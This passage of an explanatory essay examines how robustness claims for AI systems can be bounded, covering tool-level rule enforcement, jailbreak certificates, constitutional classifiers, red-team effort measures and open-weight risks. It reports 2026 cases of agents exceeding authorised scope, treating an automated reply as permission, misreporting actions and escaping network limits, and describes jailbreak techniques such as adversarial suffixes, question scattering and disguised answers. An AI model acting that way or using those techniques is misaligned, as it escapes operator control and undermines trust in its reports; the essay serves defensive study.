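|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
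| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, users trying to cause a violation | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

For the airline agent with GPT-5, the researchers could not classify a further 10% of tasks. With the rules in force, the violation rate was necessarily 0% everywhere, because the same code that blocked violations also defined what counted as one. A badly written rule would also have produced a 0% rate.

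Task success is the more informative result, because people often object that restrictions make agents less useful. It rose in every comparison, although the airline differences could easily be chance (GPT-5's improvement was one task out of 50). The gains for the car assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent often recovers because the software returns an error message identifying the rule it broke. Without the block, an agent could wrongly cancel a flight and have no chance to correct the mistake.

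A version of the medical agent with two general-purpose tools committed violations on 39% of ordinary tasks and 78% of adversarial ones, more often than the version with eight specific tools. The narrower tools therefore seem to have prevented some violations even without added rules, though the agent using them succeeded on slightly fewer ordinary tasks (59% against 64%).

### Refunds above $50

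Hong and colleagues mention, but did not test, a typical company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. If the retailer put this rule in the system prompt, the model would usually follow it. The retailer can instead give the assistant a single refund function, which takes an order number and an amount. If the amount is above $50, the function checks for a matching approval in a table that only supervisors' accounts can change. If there is no approval, it pays nothing and returns an error.

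The retailer can now claim the following:

for every input x: if the system pays refund r, then amount(r) ≤ $50 or a supervisor approved r

This claim has no domain D and no failure rate ε. A customer can write in Latin, threaten to sue or paste in a jailbreak, and the seller can hide instructions in the product page. Any of these may lead the model to request a $900 refund, but the function will still check the amount against the $50 limit. Nobody has to list the possible inputs or estimate how often they occur, because the claim is bounded by an action. A tester can still refute it by finding one unapproved refund over $50.

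The number of attempts also stops mattering, because the comparison gives the same result on every try. A claim with a 0.1% failure rate is nearly worthless against someone who tries 3,000 times. The attacker bound is defined by access. It covers anyone who can supply text, including customers and sellers, but not people who can edit the code or log in as a supervisor.

The argument depends on the refund function being the assistant's only way to move money. Security engineers call this complete mediation, meaning every use of a resource passes through the check. If the assistant can also issue vouchers or change the price of a past order, it may give away money even while the claim about refunds stays true.

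Checking the claim takes much less work than proving a property of a neural network. The ACAS Xu proofs had to account for 300 neurons per network, whereas a reviewer here has to read a few lines of code, check the permissions and try amounts on either side of $50. The claim also still holds if the model changes, because the refund function works the same way whichever model calls it.

### What the refund rule leaves open

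The rule does not limit what the assistant tells people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about refunds for bereavement fares. A check on payments would not have prevented that loss, because a wrong answer caused it. The retailer can use fixed text for its refund policy, as Hong and colleagues suggest for cancellation summaries, but only for questions it has anticipated.

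Harmful text gets through for the same reason. The assistant might insult a customer, or explain how to mix dangerous cleaning products, without calling a tool. A strict format could bound the text as well by limiting the assistant to prepared answers, but the retailer would then have little use for a general-purpose model.

The assistant can also misuse the actions it is allowed to take. If 400 people each persuade it to give them a $50 refund for goods they never returned, the retailer loses $20,000, even though every payment complies with the rule. Another rule could cap unapproved refunds at $2,000 a day, which would bound the daily loss from this kind of fraud whatever the model does. But if a fraudster used up the cap early in the day, honest customers would have to wait for a supervisor to approve their refunds.

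Finally, the rule or its code may be wrong. If the function checks each payment separately, the assistant can refund a $120 order in three payments of $40. If the function ignores the currency, it will pay 50 pounds without approval. The retailer can fix these two problems by adding up the payments for each order and converting currencies, but only if somebody anticipates them. Approvals can also fail, since a false summary from the assistant may lead a supervisor who reads nothing else to approve a large refund. Writing good rules takes knowledge of the job. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable medical rules, such as which dosage units suit which drugs, because they lacked the expertise to write them.

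### Agents outside their authorised scope in 2026

A refund function does one thing, but many general-purpose agents have a command line and internet access, which allow far more actions than anyone could write individual rules for. Their operators often state the scope of a task in words, and agents went beyond that scope in several tests in 2026.

In late July, AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running without some of its usual safeguards, took the other two. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knew of no resulting harm. AISI has since changed the security of its test environment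 and published a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

In September the institute reported on simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again without the safeguards that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after the testers rewrote the instructions to say exactly what was in scope. The main limitation, according to the institute, is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

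GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Such a reply would have no effect on the retailer's refund function, because the function checks a table for a supervisor's entry and does not interpret messages.

OpenAI says that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, since each is an average over a different set of situations, and nobody has declared either set to be a domain in which the model should work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a September revision, acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

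At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports the reasons that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the *Wall Street Journal*. In internal tests, the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking back, and it did not always report its actions accurately. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. An agent that treats a missing permission as another obstacle would push through it and go outside that scope.

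Limits outside the model also failed in 2026, because people had set them up wrongly or left gaps. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models taking part in cybersecurity tests had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that this was a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours.

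OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It cut off the models' internet access and had resumed training by 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cutting the connection bounds the models' actions in the same way as the refund function, but far more crudely. If no route to the internet remains, no prompt can make a model attack an outside system over it. The same restriction would also stop the retailer's assistant from looking up a parcel on a courier's website.

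## Can an unconfined model carry a robustness claim bounded in some other way?

The retailer could make a firm claim about refunds because every refund passed through one function. A general-purpose chat assistant mostly writes text, which passes through no such function, and it has no operational design domain either. Its developer can still try to bound a claim by how much an attacker changes a prompt, by one kind of harm, by the effort an attack takes, or by how people will probably use the model.

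### Up to 20 added tokens

In 2023, researchers found that a short string of gibberish at the end of a harmful request could make a chat model comply. They also found a way to generate such strings automatically. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, responded with a procedure called erase-and-check, which supports this claim:

if the filter flags request P, the system flags P + α for every string α of at most d tokens

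Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads, and the filter is a model that labels a text as harmful or safe. Suppose d is 20 and an attacker adds 12 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request. The system first runs the filter on the whole prompt. It then deletes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter again after each deletion. After 12 deletions, only the original request is left. If the filter flags that request on its own, the system treats the whole prompt as harmful, whichever 12 tokens the attacker chose.

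Measuring this guarantee doesn't require running an attack, because the certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered requests. The rate on unaltered requests was 92% for a filter based on Llama 2, tested on 520 requests from AdvBench, and 100% for a small classifier trained for the job, tested on 120. When the small classifier was used without the deletions, an attack tuned to it cut its detection rate from 100% to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

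The procedure takes much more computation if the attacker can put tokens anywhere other than the end. For a 50-token prompt, the filter has to check 20 shortened versions if the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, 810 if the attacker can insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, and about 18 million if the attacker can scatter just six tokens through the prompt. Kumar and colleagues measured 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, even with the small classifier and short prompts. Each check could also flag a harmless prompt by mistake, although both filters still passed at least 97% of harmless prompts with up to 20 deletions from the end.

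A certificate for one request does not carry over to a reworded version. Suppose the attacker replaces the name of a toxin with the word "protein" and asks for the same procedure. Deleting words cannot restore the name, so the filter never checks the original request, which it would have flagged. The reworded request is a new P, and the certificate covers it only if the filter flags it on its own. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the request itself for later work.

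A collection of harmful requests has therefore taken the place of the missing domain D. The 92% is an average over AdvBench, which Kaur found quite unlike what real users type. By the rule of three, the small classifier's 120 detections without a miss support only the claim that its miss rate is below about 2.5%, and only for requests like those in the test.

### Certificates that rely on random changes

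Later certificates mostly use smoothing, in which the system makes several copies of a prompt, alters each at random and combines the model's answers. SmoothLLM, an early version, changes random characters, which often breaks gibberish attacks because they tend to be brittle. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of breaking an attack, a majority of 11 copies will be safe about 99% of the time.

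SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. In its experiments, attack success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, without dropping to zero at any particular number. The paper's own certificate allows an attack to survive with a small probability ε. This is more believable, but the estimate of ε has to come from known attacks, and ε will be larger for a new attack that tolerates changes better.

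Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, bound the number of tokens an attacker may change, which covers some replacements as well as additions. Their defence keeps the fixed structure of the prompt intact and removes random parts of the rest. Suppose that part has 100 tokens, the attacker has changed r of them, and each copy keeps a random 20. The chance that a copy contains none of the attacker's tokens is

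C(100 − r, 20) / C(100, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For r = 3 this is 51%, so about half of the copies are free of the attacker's influence. For r = 10 it is under 10%. A guarantee of this sort will probably cover a few changed words, but an attacker who rewrites the request can change nearly all of them.

On Llama-3, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. These attacks use the model's internal calculations to search for effective text. The usefulness score on harmless requests was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. The 1.2% is a test result for those attacks, though, and the certificate covers only changes within its limit. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a guaranteed defence that also works for closed models, because the defence only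 needs to send prompts and read answers. The paper also reports success against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

Bounding a robustness claim by how much the input changes made sense for photographs, where a small change to every pixel usually leaves a lorry looking like a lorry. But two requests for the same recipe may have no words in common, so a certificate that covers a limited number of token changes can be sound and still leave out the easiest attack, rewording the request.

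### Eight questions about weapons

A developer can instead bound the claim by a named harm, such as detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The claim then needs a test for what counts as help.

Anthropic has built its claim around universal jailbreaks, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as prompting strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues reason that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a process has ten steps, and an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call their own similar model illustrative, and it probably overstates the protection, since a real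 attacker can retry the steps that failed.

The defence uses two classifiers around the model, one for prompts and one for answers. Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, about permitted and forbidden content. It then has a language model generate examples from the rules and trains the classifiers on those examples. The answer classifier scores the text as the model produces it and can stop the model mid-sentence.

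Anthropic then invited 405 people to try to break a prototype. It gave them ten questions to get the model to answer and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitting 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, although nine answered more than six. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

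A more practical version, trained to guard only against chemical weapons misuse, cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%.

### What later testing found

Further testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found two ways past this design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a harmless-looking document and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. Such tricks can also make the model less competent. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one such trick and to 49% under another. The smaller drop is more worrying because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking will find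 a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

They then built three successors. The first evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The second adds an initial classifier that uses less compute, so that the main classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges. In the third, the initial classifier is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier.

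| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that answered every question | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
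| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. In the headline comparison, refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new design explains less of that fall than the comparison suggests, since the system in the first row already refused only 0.073%.

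The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the rates suggest. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the two-stage system without a probe, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. At the rate in the first row, this would happen about 12% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but testers build on what nearly worked, so the real uncertainty is larger.

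The zeros in the table also apply only to the paid programme. Expert testers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. As of January 2026, nobody had reported one for the final system.

A claim about a named harm can also fail because the harm is poorly defined. The graders used lists of expected details, and some testers scored well by getting very long answers full of loosely related chemistry. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggested. The definition can also be too narrow, since a claim about universal jailbreaks doesn't cover someone who already knows most of a procedure and needs only two answers. In the 2025 programme, a software error also let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, so a claim that was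 true of the classifier would have been false of the product.

### Ten minutes or seven hours

Even if testers can break every system, they can measure how long each one takes to break. A claim about attacker effort has the form "a skilled attacker with ordinary access needs at least T hours to find a universal jailbreak for this kind of harm". Such a claim resembles the effort score that security analysts give an attack on a vehicle, except that testers measure the time by attacking the system.

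AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But finding one for biological misuse took its experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives the times as ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement "between model generations", but AISI reports rising effort only for certain models and certain kinds of request.

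An effort claim has to specify both the model and the harm. Davies contrasts five hours of jailbreaking effort for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also finds that a model's general capability explains only about 10% of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to break. He attributes gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

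An attacker's effort can also be measured in money. The testing organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. An advantage of bounding the claim by cost is that FAR.AI's figure still holds if this jailbreak cost more than $14,000 to find, whereas the claim "nobody can jailbreak this model" would be false. But the figure doesn't cover narrow jailbreaks, such as the alleged one for cyberattacks that, according to the same article, led the American government to shut down access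 to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch.

### Whose hours count?

The tester who found the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours, and all the testers together spent 1,736. A developer could report either number as the effort needed, though they differ by a factor of 58. The 30-hour figure excludes the time spent by everyone who gave up. The 1,736-hour figure is a better guide to what an average tester should expect, but it is based on only one success.

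For public safety, the fastest attacker matters more than the average one. If each attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding within ten hours, and 300 try, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds in that time. That person can then publish the method, and everybody else can copy it in a few minutes. So the claim also has to state how many people are trying, and how quickly the developer finds and blocks published methods.

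In a safety case against misuse, a developer can use an effort estimate as one step. The developer first estimates how many people would try to get help with a weapon and how long they would persist. It then argues that few of them would last long enough to break the safeguards, and that it would notice and ban many of those who did. Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, or roughly 3,400 in 30 hours. A bounty programme lets testers carry on, but if a developer banned accounts after 50 flagged attempts, an ordinary attacker working the same way might need about 70 accounts. The estimate of who would try is the weakest step, because it rests on guesses about people the developer has never met.

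The measured effort needed to break a model can also drop sharply when somebody finds a better method, and a high score on a fixed test mostly reflects resistance to earlier attacks. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, including some kinds that were absent from their training, but people who adapted to that design still found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. The small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained went from perfect to useless once an attack targeted it.

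Automation changes the effort an attack requires most abruptly. In 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, a defence that people had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of work. A robustness claim stated in human hours therefore needs a date and a list of the attackers' tools. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, since checking each one separately is unlikely to stop such an automated attack.

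### One in 10,000, ten thousand times

The remaining way to bound a claim is by the model's expected use. The developer claims that if the next n requests resemble the ones it sampled, the chance that any of them produces a forbidden output is below some figure.

Rare failures add up quickly at the scale of a popular service. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a forbidden output, the chance of at least one in 10,000 attempts is

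1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

A developer who tested the same model on 1,000 requests would see no failures about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, that result would support a failure rate below 0.3%, which could still mean thousands of failures a day for a service that handles millions of daily requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by estimating the probability that each request produces a bad answer, instead of only recording whether it did. That probability may be one in a million. For most requests it is negligible, and the risk comes largely from the few worst ones. A larger deployment will include worse requests than the test did, so forecasting its risk requires estimating how much worse they will be.

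Their method fits a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test, after a transformation, and extends the line. In effect, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, so the forecast continues like this:

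| Requests | Exponent | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |

The developer has never seen a bad answer, but can expect at least one of 100,000 such requests to produce a bad answer about once in 60 tries.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst request in sets of up to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

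Predicting the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment was harder. With 1,000 test requests, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so a forecast of 1% could easily mean 0.05% or 20%. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a telltale keyword. Its forecasts of whether the worst request would produce such an answer more than half the time were right three times out of four.

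None of the test deployments was more than 1,000 times as large as the sample, so extending the line much further is risky. In the example, the worst request in a billion would have a probability of about 45%. If the exponent shrank to 0.8 of its size instead of two-thirds at each step after the first 1,000 requests, that probability would be 9%. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of requests but haven't been able to check, because generating that many would cost too much.

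The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. The assumption would fail if a new use spread within a month, or if one person noticed which requests nearly work and wrote more of them. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to live traffic, where the developer could watch the highest probability rise and keep refitting the line. This would be something like a runtime monitor for a model without a domain, though it would detect gradual changes much better than a sudden new attack.

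### What the impossibility results assume

Two theoretical results may seem to rule out any such claim. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within its own mathematical framework, that if a model has a non-zero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. Training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it therefore cannot protect against every prompt.

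The framework treats a model as a mixture of characters, and a prompt as evidence about which one is speaking. Suppose the odds start at a million to one against a malicious character, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to appear in a conversation with that character as in one without it. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. After 30 they are about 1,000 to one in favour.

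The proof assumes that the bad behaviour forms a distinct part of the mixture, which the prompt can gradually make more likely. This assumption is reasonable for a model that knows how to make a nerve agent and has learned to refuse. It fits less well if the model never learned the procedure, since there may be no part of the mixture that would describe it correctly. The theorem also shows only that a prompt exists, not that anybody can find it in seven hours or for $14,000, or that it fits within the length a service accepts. And it covers only the model's own output, not a filter around the model or the retailer's refund function.

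*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and filtering answers can both be computationally infeasible. A filter usually uses much less computing power than the model it guards. An attacker can therefore, in principle, lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. The filter then can't distinguish the request from a harmless one locked in the same way.

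The cryptographic assumptions are hard to reject because banks and websites already rely on them, but the rest of the setup is easier to avoid. The paper describes its result as applying when the filter has only black-box access to the model, meaning that it sees only prompts and answers. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal activations, which may show what the model has unlocked. A developer could also run a filter as powerful as the model, which would roughly double the cost, or refuse every prompt that the filter can't read, which would block some harmless ones.

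So neither result refutes a claim that states a limit on the attacker. They are arguments against two unbounded claims: that training has made a model safe against every prompt, and that a filter using little compute will catch every harmful prompt. A developer who makes either claim has to explain which assumption of the proof its system does not meet.

### Once anyone can download the weights

Most of these bounds depend on the developer running the model. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and leave out the parts they don't like.

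An attacker with a copy of the model can run it without erase-and-check or the classifiers. The attacker can also train the model further until it stops refusing, or use full access to its calculations to search for attack prompts. The developer can't limit the number of attempts or ban the attacker, and has no logs from which to sample expected use. If someone discovers a new attack, the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies already downloaded. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effect.

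Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That may understate the difference for a determined attacker, who can use further training to permanently remove an open-weight model's refusals and then needs no jailbreak.

Some robustness claims can still be made about open models. A bank that runs one on its own servers can put a classifier around it and make a claim about what customers can get the product to do. The attacker bound then covers people who use the bank's service. Such a claim is useful if the harm is a false statement about a mortgage, but nearly useless if the harm is a weapons recipe, since the attacker can use a private copy of the model instead.

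The developer of an open model could also claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, for example because the training data left out the relevant science. This claim doesn't depend on anyone's filter. But its bound on the attacker has to include further training, and should state how much data and computing power the attacker can use to teach the model the missing science.

Open models also limit how much the public benefits from a robustness claim about a closed model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones in capability by four to eight months. If that still holds, a safeguard that makes a closed model very hard to misuse keeps a dangerous ability out of reach for less than a year, unless developers of open models also find a way to withhold it.
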